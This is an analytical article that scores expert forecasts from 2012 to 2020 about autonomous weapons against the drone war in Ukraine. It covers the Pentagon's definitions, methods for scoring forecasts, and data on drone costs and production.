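# How well did experts predict autonomous weapons? Forecasts from 2012 to 2020 scored against the drone war in Ukraine

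## The weapons, the forecasters and the war

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Between 2012 and 2020, campaign groups, AI researchers, think tanks and armed forces published many predictions about how cheap such weapons would become, whether jamming would push armies towards them, how well software would tell soldiers from civilians, whether the weapons would attack in swarms, and how defences would affect them. There was little evidence to check these predictions against at the time, but the war in Ukraine has produced a great deal since Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Molloy calls it the first war to see uncrewed vehicles used on anything close to this scale in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study from the Australian Army's research centre that draws on 38 interviews.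 Russia and Ukraine are still fighting in December 2026, so the evidence is incomplete.

The war in Ukraine is an awkward test of these forecasts. Most of its drones have a human pilot or fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch. Whether any of the others count as autonomous weapons depends on how the term is defined and on software details that outsiders can seldom see.

### The drones and the jammers

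A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area until a target is found, then destroys itself by crashing into it. It falls between a missile, which a crew normally fires at a known target, and an armed aircraft, which returns to base after an attack.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small drone whose pilot sees through its camera, usually by wearing goggles. The pilot often crashes it into the target with an explosive on board. One of Molloy's interviewees described flying small drones as a childhood hobby that had become a main way of destroying infantry and equipment. Ukrainian units turn the same drone into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by changing what it carries, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

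Long-range attack drones fly one-way missions of tens to thousands of kilometres. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed, of which Russia builds its own version, the Geran. The older models have piston engines. The newest Gerans have jet engines and reach up to 600 kilometres per hour, more than three times as fast as the older models (Basmat, 2026, *800 Russian jet-powered drones launched over 4 days*).

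These categories overlap. Molloy describes FPV drones as miniature loitering munitions, and some Russian fixed-wing drones carry a smaller FPV drone towards the front and release it there.

Nearly all of these drones depend on radio, either for the pilot's commands and video or for satellite navigation. Jamming uses radio interference to cut a drone off from one or the other. It is part of electronic warfare, the wider contest over radio waves. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer compares the pilot's signal to a song, the crudest jammer to a much bigger loudspeaker, and a subtler jammer to a second rapper performing at the same speed. A related technique, spoofing, feeds the drone a false signal that it processes as real. Depending on its programming, a jammed drone may fly on or turn back to the last place where it had a stable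 signal.

An army that keeps losing drones to radio jamming can replace the radio link or rely on it less. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable as it flies. The pilot steers through this cable until impact, and radio jamming does not affect it. With terminal guidance, a human chooses the target and software steers the drone through the last stretch, so losing the link near the end matters less.

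### Who selects the target

Definitions of autonomous weapons usually start from Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described it as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and, judging by the wording in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), changed the definition only by dropping the word "human".

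The 2012 glossary defines target selection as the decision to attack a particular target or a specific group of targets. Finding objects, tracking them and even ranking them for an operator do not count as selection. A weapon that does all this but attacks only what a person has selected is "semi-autonomous", and the glossary gives terminal guidance as an example. It also classes many homing missiles as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if a person watches and can stop it. The department called this kind "human-supervised".

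One can put these categories in order by following a single FPV drone through successive versions of its software:

- Under remote control the pilot finds the target and steers all the way in. The Directive leaves out munitions that an operator guides by hand, so this drone probably falls outside it altogether.
- With terminal guidance the pilot finds and marks the target, and software flies the last stretch.
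- With target recognition added, software draws the pilot's attention to likely vehicles or people, and the pilot still picks one.
- With target selection by machine, the pilot (if there is one) sends the drone to an area, and software decides which object or person there to attack.

Under the Directive only the last of these is an autonomous weapon, and the Directive does not forbid it. Commanders may use human-supervised systems to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided the systems do not select people as targets. Three senior officials must approve other lethal designs before development and again before fielding. Even the colonel in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office misread the policy, saying in 2021 that it required the military to keep a human in the decision. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous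 Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that he was "simply wrong".

Suppose a pilot flies an FPV drone along a road, sees a truck and marks it on the screen. The software locks on to the truck, and a moment later jamming cuts the pilot's link. The drone flies on alone and hits the truck. Does it count as an autonomous weapon?

Under the Directive, the drone was not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the truck and the software homed in on it. The drone also complied with the Directive's rule for lost links, which bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from going on to attack something that no authorised operator had selected.

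Anyone who thinks human control includes the power to change one's mind will be less satisfied, because once the link has gone, nobody can call off the attack if the crew climb out with their hands up. The software also has to identify, frame by frame, which part of the image is still the truck. If the truck passes behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the drone may follow the tractor, and then no human chose the thing it hit. Under the Directive, that would be an "unintended engagement" by a semi-autonomous weapon, meaning an accident, though a critic could fairly say that the machine chose a target badly.

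Changing one instruction, so that a drone that loses its target looks for another vehicle, makes the drone an autonomous weapon by the Directive's definition. The airframe, camera and chip stay the same. An observer at the roadside could not tell the two versions apart, and the wreckage might not show which one it was.

Something close to this second version was in dispute in Kyiv in December 2026. On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs, killing nine people. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jamming had cut off the drones' satellite navigation and radio control, and that they were using onboard systems to pick targets more or less anywhere (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026). He based this on the scattered pattern of the hits, and as a Ukrainian official he has reasons to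 present the jamming as a success. Kryzhanivska (2026), in the weekly newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. An analyst in the same issue thought Russia was using the daytime raids to calibrate optical terminal guidance. These two descriptions of the same week's attacks on Kyiv put the drones on different rungs of the ladder.

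People disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist partly because they use different definitions. Since the 1980s, navies have had guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and in that mode the guns meet the Directive's definition. Human Rights Watch nonetheless wrote in 2013 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. In its study of Ukraine, CSIS found no true autonomy on the battlefield, but it defined autonomy as the ability to pursue goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A drone could select and kill the wrong person while falling far short of that standard. The study also covers no fighting after December 2024, two years before the raids on Kyiv.

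### The forecasters and the treaty talks

The campaign groups wanted a ban. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had published their first report on the subject two days before the Directive came out, and in April 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began work as a coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch. Its case combined two forecasts. *Shaking the Foundations*, published by Human Rights Watch in 2014, argued that machines were very unlikely in the foreseeable future to acquire the judgement that lawful killing requires, and that weapons technology was moving quickly towards autonomy. The campaigners feared that states would field the weapons before they were good enough. AI researchers joined in with an open letter in July 2015, partly because they did not want weapons work to taint their field. Both groups meant their predictions as warnings, and hoped that governments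 would act to stop the worst of them from coming true.

Think tanks and academics had different aims. Many wrote for officials who had to decide what to buy and which rules to accept, and they tended to pair their forecasts with recommendations. Some had close ties to government. Scharre, for example, led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original Directive and later explained the updated version for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank (Scharre, 2023).

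Armed forces made forecasts to plan. They had budgets to defend and weapons to order years ahead, and they wanted to keep their options open. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for a researchers' group that supported a ban on autonomous weapons, Gubrud (2012) saw the Directive at first glance as "a stony rejection" of a ban, since it presumed that the United States would go on to build and use these weapons. The Directive was also a planning document. Its drafters required tests against adversaries who adapt, and listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure.

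The three groups debated at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular kinds of weapons. In November 2013, 117 of its member states agreed to hold a first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Supporters of a treaty argued that existing law was never written for machines that decide whom to attack, while opponents replied that the laws of war already cover all weapons, including autonomous ones. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, and the talks went on for more than ten years without producing a treaty.

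The talks were still going in November 2026, when the convention's review conference in Geneva again failed to open treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law was enough. By the campaign's count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account from the pro-treaty side, reports that during the last night "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" in the draft and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. The delegates adopted a text that gives a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, but leaves open whether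 it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. So there has been no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons at any point in the war in Ukraine.

### The drone war, February 2022 to December 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion began on 24 February 2022, and that autumn Russia started sending Shaheds against Ukrainian cities. At the front, small drones went from improvised aids to standard weapons as Ukrainian output rose from thousands a year in 2022 to millions by 2025. Molloy dates the end of the "hobbyist era" to about the middle of 2024, and by the end of that year Ukraine had built FPV drones into its assault units at scale. Jamming increased too, and fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance spread in response between 2024 and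 2026. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, although CSIS notes that people were steering the machines remotely. In late August 2026 Russia turned to day-and-night raids with jet-powered drones. Basmat reported the Ukrainian president's count of about 800 in four days. Kyiv then suffered civilian casualties on 16 of the first 24 days of September, according to Meduza's *Russia is wearing down Kyiv's air defenses with near-daily drone attacks* (2026). The raid of 2 December, in which drones apparently chose their own targets, followed these attacks. A day later, *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Katola, 2026) noted that Russia had used more than 10,000 on one day in October. On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were now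 shooting down 80% of the jet-powered drones, but that the remaining 20% still made for "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

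## How to score a prediction about weapons

One study found that forecasts of military technology looking 20 to 30 years ahead were 76% accurate. Another, which covered technology more broadly, found that only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. The results differ partly because the studies defined success differently, and predictions about autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty. If a drone picks its own target once, on a test range, it may be unclear whether that is what the forecaster predicted.

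### Why one study found 76% and the other 14%

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses how accurately writers of the 1990s predicted the weapons of 2020. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director. They took 81 statements from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on the future of warfare, the findings of an army planning project, and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields, producing 637 assessments, with at least four for each statement.

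A forecast counted as entirely true if the technology had reached readiness level 8 in any technologically developed country. On the Pentagon's scale, which ends at 9, level 8 means that a real system exists and has passed its tests, and level 9 means that it has also worked on actual missions. Kott and Perconti stopped at 8 because armies can prove a weapon in battle only if there is a war, and they did not want to mix forecasts of technology with forecasts of politics. A system also qualified if it was on sale or if some force was using it experimentally. The scientists could give partial credit in steps of about a quarter, though most of their marks were 0 or 1. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to whoever knew the field best.

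The mean score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87. Those about physical technologies, such as guns, missiles, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The difference is probably not due to chance (p = 0.0044 on one way of counting and 0.035 on a stricter one). *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar split in a list of forecasts from 1967, where about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than 50% of the others.

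A little of this gap arises because some statements contradict each other. The lowest-scoring category was line-of-sight weapons, with a mean of 0.50 over nine statements. One statement was that combat aircraft would carry a powerful laser, and another was that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. The category contains a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. At most one statement in each pair could be right, so the category could hardly have scored above 0.78.

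Several of the 81 statements describe something close to an autonomous weapon. The novel had a gun that would find a target and fire by itself. Three of the five sources included the forecast that swarms of loitering munitions "will be able to destroy numerous ground targets". That forecast belongs to a category of weapons for targets out of the shooter's sight, which averaged 0.75. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019), which explains the study to a wider audience, uses it as an example. Because the forecast is worded "will be able to", one convincing trial anywhere by 2020 would make it true, even if no army ever used a swarm in war.

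*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, restates the result as "76% or better", depending on how one defines an accurate forecast. In the original study, the figure rises to 81% if every statement that scored at least a half counts as accurate, and to 89% if every statement that pointed in a direction where research had advanced and was still active counts. A forecast can pass that last test even if the weapon never exists.

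Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, set a harder test, in which the event had to happen close to the year the forecaster gave. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon, which is the time between when the forecast was made and the date it gave. Suppose someone predicted in 2015 that an army would first use a certain kind of drone in combat in 2025. The horizon is ten years and the allowed error is three, so the forecast succeeds if the first use falls between 2022 and 2028. If the first use comes in 2021, the forecast fails, just as it would if the drone were never used in combat. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for eleven years or more.

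Kott and Perconti note that their own figure is far higher than this 14%, but they asked whether a thing existed by a certain date, while Fye and colleagues asked whether it arrived around a certain date. A follow-up by one of Fye's co-authors gives an idea of how much that difference matters. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the 30% rule to 423 older forecasts about technology, population, energy and the economy. The predicted event had happened in 236 cases (56%), but it fell within the allowed time in only 152 (36%), so 84 forecasts counted as failures even though the event had happened.

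Timing therefore explains a good part of the difference between the two studies, but probably not all of it. Kott and Perconti also set a low bar for saying that a technology existed, gave partial credit, and left out statements too vague to judge, such as one about the "growing role of information". They removed hedges too, so "It is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" became "X will be available". This could lose a cautious writer a point or give one to a writer who was only speculating. The two studies also scored different forecasts, from different decades. Finally, Kott and Perconti were army scientists scoring forecasts for an army laboratory, and their study recommended such forecasts as a guide to research spending. This gave them some reason to be generous, although nothing in the results shows that they were.

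Mullins calls the 30% figure subjective and calculates that a random guess would pass the rule 21% of the time, or 60% of the time if the allowance were 100% of the horizon. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that paid for the follow-up, finds the random-guess comparison unconvincing and advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. One of its objections is that the study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first occur. Many forecasts make no such claim. A forecast that armies will have a weapon "by 2025" is still correct if they have it in 2019.

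### Forecasts that state a probability

The Brier score is a standard way to score forecasts given as probabilities. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not happen, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they really believe.

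Few of the forecasts about autonomous weapons come with a probability, which is typical of long-range forecasting. In the exercises that Open Philanthropy looked at, forecasters often didn't say how confident they were, or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which can stand for very different probabilities.

One could translate the words into numbers. Mullins took "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" to mean a chance above 60% and scored all four as predictions that the event would occur, but treated forecasts with "may" or "could" as coin tosses and excluded them. That is reasonable for sorting forecasts into yes and no. Setting "likely" at 75% and calculating a Brier score to two decimal places would be much less reasonable, since the score would depend mostly on the number chosen for each word.

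### The rule for the forecasts below

Kott and Perconti's reason for stopping at readiness level 8 no longer holds for drones, because a large war has now tested them. But what happened at the front is not a fair test of every forecast, since some forecasters only said that a thing was possible. The roboticist Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that developing and deploying a technology involve four very different time scales, and that people make outrageously wrong predictions by jumping between them. Some older evidence also supports scoring a technology separately from its consequences. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what followed, and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology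 itself.

The scoring rule therefore starts by asking which of four thresholds a forecast was about.

| Threshold | What has to have happened | Wording that usually implies it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | A working system has done it in a test or trial | "will be able to", "could" |
| Used in combat | At least one force has done it against an enemy | "will use", "will fight with" |
| Used routinely at scale | Ordinary units do it week after week, and commanders count on it | "widespread", "standard" |
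| Changed the course of fighting | Armies had to fight differently because of it, or a campaign went another way | "will transform", "will decide" |

A statement that something "could" happen is scored at the lowest threshold, because a demonstration is enough to show that it is possible. Mullins excluded such statements, but campaigners and think tanks often wrote that way, and leaving them all out would remove many of the best-known warnings. Reading "could" as "will" would be unfair, because it can make sense to ask for a ban on something with only a one-in-ten chance of happening.

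Each forecast then gets a content score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, based on how much of it came true at the threshold the forecaster named. A score of 1 means that everything of substance came true, and 0.75 means that something secondary did not. A forecast gets 0.5 if about half of it came true and 0.25 if only a minor part did. A part that reached only a lower threshold gets no credit. For example, if a forecaster said that armies would use a weapon routinely and they have only tested it, that part counts as wrong.

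Timing is scored separately, so that a forecaster who was right about the weapon but wrong about the year gets credit for the weapon. The predicted event is marked early, on time, late or not yet due. "On time" uses the 30% allowance from Fye and colleagues, but here an early arrival doesn't lower the content score. Their results also support scoring the two separately, because experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

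A forecast made in 2015 for 2025 is therefore not late until the end of 2028. If a forecast uses a phrase instead of a year, Mullins's dictionary can sometimes convert it into a number of years ("a few years" is three, and "the near future" is one to five). A forecast without a usable date gets a content score but no timing verdict.

A forecast that something will not happen by a certdate is right for as long as it has not happened, so its content score is provisional until that date passes.

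To apply the whole rule to another invented forecast, suppose someone wrote in 2015 that by 2025 armies would routinely use ground robots to evacuate the wounded and clear mines. Ordinary units began to move their wounded this way in 2023. The mine-clearing robots did well in trials but were not used beyond them. The forecast was about routine use, and only half of it came true, so it scores 0.5, with the timing verdict "on time". Under Kott and Perconti's rule it would score 1, because both kinds of robot exist and have passed their tests. Mullins splits double forecasts in two and would record one success and one failure.

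### Where the rule is weak

Ten scientists scored Kott and Perconti's forecasts, and they could disagree completely. For the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew, most gave 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0, though they were all looking at published information about the same machines. The content scores for autonomous weapons come from a single scorer, so a difference of 0.25 between two forecasts means very little. The reasons are printed with each score so that readers can reach a different score.

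Vague wording causes much of the disagreement. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another forecast in the same set was that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, although the bazooka had been around since 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed they were misreading it. In 2014, Human Rights Watch made a similarly vague forecast about autonomous weapons, that machines were very unlikely to acquire the necessary judgement "in the foreseeable future". Mullins's dictionary classes "foreseeable" as too vague to analyse on its own.

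Dropping every vague forecast would reward people for being vague and could remove good forecasters. When Dan Luu scored a group of well-known futurists, he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. He could not give the trend-watcher John Naisbitt a percentage because his predictions were too vague, but he thought Naisbitt had probably got the big picture better than all but one of the others. The scores below use the most natural reading of a vague forecast at the time it was made. A forecast that no outcome could have counted against gets no score.

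Some forecasts are also much easier than others. Someone who said in 2015 that small drones would get cheaper would deserve a 1 but would have shown almost no foresight. Open Philanthropy suggests comparing forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend in a straight line or polling educated people at the time. For most claims about weapons, nobody did either. The reasons given beside each score therefore have to cover what a sensible person would have expected anyway, because the score doesn't reflect it.

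Campaigners' warnings can fail to come true because governments acted on them. There was no treaty banning autonomous weapons, so this mostly doesn't complicate the scoring. A forecast of the form "unless states ban these weapons, X will follow" has had its condition met, and one can score X like any other prediction. Smaller acts of restraint are harder to deal with. The Pentagon's directive, for example, required special approval before commanders could use human-supervised systems to select people as targets. If a predicted weapon failed to appear, a rule like this might be one of the causes. A warning gets the benefit of the doubt only if one can identify a specific decision that might have prevented the outcome, because otherwise no warning could ever be wrong.

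The choice of which forecasts to score can make experts look brilliant or foolish. Open Philanthropy found that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, believers list predictions that look prescient and sceptics list famous failures. Kott and Perconti did better by searching for everything from 1990 to 2000 that dealt with the year 2020 and setting conditions for what to include. The best-known documents on autonomous weapons are a biased sample, because people remember predictions that were alarming or that events later seemed to bear out. An average score for those documents would not represent experts in general.

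Kott and Perconti found that relying on open sources was a minor handicap, but they were asking whether a machine existed, which manufacturers like to advertise. It is much harder to find out whether software or a person chose a particular truck as a target in a war. Each side also has reasons to exaggerate or conceal, so a forecast should not be scored as meeting a threshold on one side's word alone. There must also be other evidence, such as captured hardware, footage that outsiders can geolocate, or an admission that embarrasses the side making it. For example, the claim that the 29 jet-powered drones that raided Kyiv chose their own targets came from a Ukrainian official, so that raid alone would not earn a point for a forecast that machines would select targets in combat. Under this strict rule, some forecasts will score too low until better evidence comes out, perhaps years after the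 war.

Scoring predictions does not measure what the forecasters left out. If everyone writing before 2020 had missed the drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, nobody's score would fall, because there would be no statement to score. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their own study, and note that a country that fails to foresee an important weapon can suffer as badly as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes. The only way to catch such misses is to start from what mattered in the war and look for it in the forecasts. This is also somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because it is easier to say what mattered once the fighting has shown it.

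## Cheap drones in large numbers

The AI researchers who signed the July 2015 open letter based much of their warning on price. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become "ubiquitous and cheap for all significant military powers to mass-produce". Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. Their definition excluded remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. Ukraine now makes armed quadcopters by the million, but nearly all have a pilot, so the letter's score depends on how strictly its definition is applied.

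### Optimists and sceptics

Work and Brimley (2014), in *20YY*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made a similar forecast from military economics. When most shots miss, the side with more guns has a large advantage. Guided weapons had weakened that advantage, because one or two could do the work of hundreds of unguided shells. Work and Brimley expected numbers, or "mass", to matter again because America's rivals were getting guided weapons too, and crewed aircraft and ships were becoming too expensive to buy in quantity. They also expected low-cost drones to spread widely, because civilian companies were now driving progress in AI, miniaturisation and small power systems, and thought "increasingly autonomous systems" would soon replace remotely piloted ones. They put "YY" in the title to avoid arguing about the decade, so the forecast's timing can't be scored. By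 2015 Work was the US deputy secretary of defence.

T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, wrote in *The Future of Warfare* (Hammes, 2014) that start-ups, non-state groups and countries other than the United States were likely to produce "cheap, smart, and deadly drones using commercially available parts". He expected the drones to be unreliable, but thought half a swarm might still be enough to overwhelm the defences. His model for the "smart" part was farmers' drones, whose autopilots already handled everything from take-off to landing.

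*Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance* (Hammes, 2016) reported that researchers at the University of Virginia were 3D-printing a drone in a day and adding an Android phone to make a $2,500 autonomous aircraft. Hammes calculated that if printers became 100 times faster, as the industry hoped, a factory with 100 of them could make 10,000 drones a day. Hammes also predicted that armies would soon be able to buy a drone with a longer range than artillery for much less than $10,000, the price of a fuze that turns an ordinary shell into a guided one.

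Hammes thought autonomy was what made cheap drones so dangerous, because an enemy couldn't jam them and an army wouldn't need a pilot for each one. But he wrote that remote-control drones "will most likely appear first", and mentioned that hobbyists were already flying fast drones with goggles. This describes the FPV drone fairly well, about six years before it reached the front.

The sceptics looked at earlier drone programmes. Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, examined loitering munitions, surveillance drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. They argued that this was because designing advanced weapons takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other fields, and because armed forces need a large organisation to use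 what they buy. *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), by the same researchers, estimated that a single Reaper or Global Hawk, two of the largest American drones, needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. A military communications satellite programme costs billions of dollars.

*So what if Iranian drones did strike Syria?* (Good Authority, 2016) concluded that military drones were "neither easy nor cheap to produce". It acknowledged that toy-like drones were on sale for a few hundred dollars, but said those were "not going to destroy U.S. Army battalions".

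In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected "current-generation drones" to have a minimal impact on wars between states, because they fly low and slow and air defences can shoot them down. They thought swarming, stealth or higher speed might change this later. They also thought militant groups would find small drones with explosives attached useful, citing one that the Islamic State had used in October 2016 to kill two Kurdish soldiers. Their journal article, *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), predicted that drones would rarely be "winning weapons".

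### Loitering munitions and their cheaper rival

Before the war, loitering munitions were the closest thing to a cheap autonomous weapon available to study. *One way attack* (Gettinger 2023) traces them to a 1973 Pentagon project to build small drones that would circle until an enemy radar switched on and then dive into it. "We don't want a man in the loop," an Air Force general told Congress in 1975. Leaving out the operator was supposed to make the drones simpler and cheaper. The project failed after budget cuts and a shift to more complicated designs, but by the late 1980s Israel had a drone that could attack radars this way, the Harpy.

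The Harpy fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and armies were buying it decades before the first open letter about such weapons. It needs no operator because it attacks radars, which reveal their position by transmitting. A machine has to recognise a truck or a soldier by sight, which is much harder. The Harpy also wasn't especially cheap. Hammes noted in 2014 that China could carry 18 of them on one truck, but that only a well-funded state could afford to use such weapons in large numbers.

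In 2017, the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College counted roughly 35 types of one-way attack drone in use or under development in eight countries, according to Gettinger. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a broader study of autonomy that year, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017). According to SIPRI's summary, the performance of target-finding software fell rapidly in cluttered surroundings or bad weather, and humans still had to decide what to attack. Neither centre made a forecast, so neither gets a score. But someone who extended the trends in both studies would have expected many more one-way drones, with people choosing most of the targets, and would have been about right.

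By 2023 a different survey listed more than 210 types of loitering munition from 32 producer countries. About 13% were historical. That leaves around 180, five times Bard's count, though the two surveys may have defined the category differently. More than half of the 32 countries had entered the market since Bard's report. This is a problem for Gilli and Gilli's argument, which used loitering munitions as one of its three test cases.

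Some of these weapons roughly matched the forecasts. The American Switchblade is small enough for a soldier to carry. Russia's Lancet reaches tens of kilometres behind the front and threatens supply lines. The Shahed is the best match for the forecasts of cheap long-range weapons. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public event, the analyst Samuel Bendett gives quoted prices of $20,000 to $70,000 for a drone that can fly more than 1,500 kilometres. In a 2014 article, Hammes put the price of a new Tomahawk cruise missile at $1.1 million and hoped that 3D printing would bring an older model down to $470,000. The Shahed is far cheaper than either, but it is slower and has a much smaller warhead. The basic version, though, flies to coordinates that a person has entered.

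The FPV drone came from outside the arms industry. Kateryna Bondar, another speaker at the CSIS event, recalled that Ukrainian soldiers were already buying Chinese Mavic camera drones for about $2,000 each after the fighting began in 2014. Ukraine's heavy night bombers, the "Baba Yaga" drones, were originally farm machines for spraying crops. *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) quotes a volunteer instructor who called building an FPV drone "basically advanced Lego" and said some grandmothers had made hundreds. In Russia, too, volunteers and start-ups took on a growing share of the work on drones from mid-2022. Before that year, the country had relied on a few large companies, which developed expensive drones slowly.

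None of the optimists mentioned shortages of artillery shells as a cause. But the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) dates the arrival of FPV drones at the front to 2023 and describes them as a response to the lack of ammunition. The shortage gave commanders a reason to try drones that cheap parts had made possible.

### Ukrainian output from 2022 to 2026

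The figures below cover all types of drone unless the table says otherwise. Most of them go back to Ukrainian officials or companies.

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5,000 | Molloy, counting seven companies |
| 2023 | 800,000 | Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | OSW's *Game of drones* (2025) and Euromaidan Press |
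| 2025 | 4 to 4.5 million | Euromaidan Press (at least 4 million); OSW (forecast of over 4.5 million) |
| 2026 | 5 to 10 million | Estimates and official claims made during the year |

OSW, the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, is the most useful of these sources because it compares the production claims with customs data, company accounts and government contracts. The 2022 figure of 5,000 is the least reliable. An increase to 800,000 in a year would be 160-fold, and the 2022 figure probably omits drones that volunteers were assembling in many home workshops.

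Sources also disagree about how many of the drones are FPVs. Molloy describes all 4.5 million drones of 2025 as FPVs, while OSW expected a little over 2 million FPVs within a total of that size. According to Ukraine's defence minister, the army received 3 million FPVs during the year, 2.4 million of them through the ministry's procurement agency (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*).

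Figures for Ukraine's drone production in 2026 vary widely. In January a deputy defence minister said that Ukraine planned to make 7 million drones. By July President Zelensky was claiming a rate of 10 million a year and a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In late November RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) gave 8 to 9 million for FPV drones alone. The trade site TechRadar, citing independent analysts, gave only 5 to 6 million for drones of all kinds. Ukrainian officials are looking for foreign money and export customers, so they have a reason to choose the higher number.

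Procurement figures are a little firmer because they measure orders and deliveries, not what factories could make. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reported in October that the procurement agency's drone orders were 5.5 times their level of a year earlier, while deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times. The headline is wrong to describe the growth in deliveries as growth in production, because the agency may be buying a larger share of what Ukraine makes. If its deliveries of FPV drones grew at the same rate for the whole year, they would total about 8.9 million (2.4 million × 3.7). That agrees with the higher estimates, but both inputs come from the same ministry.

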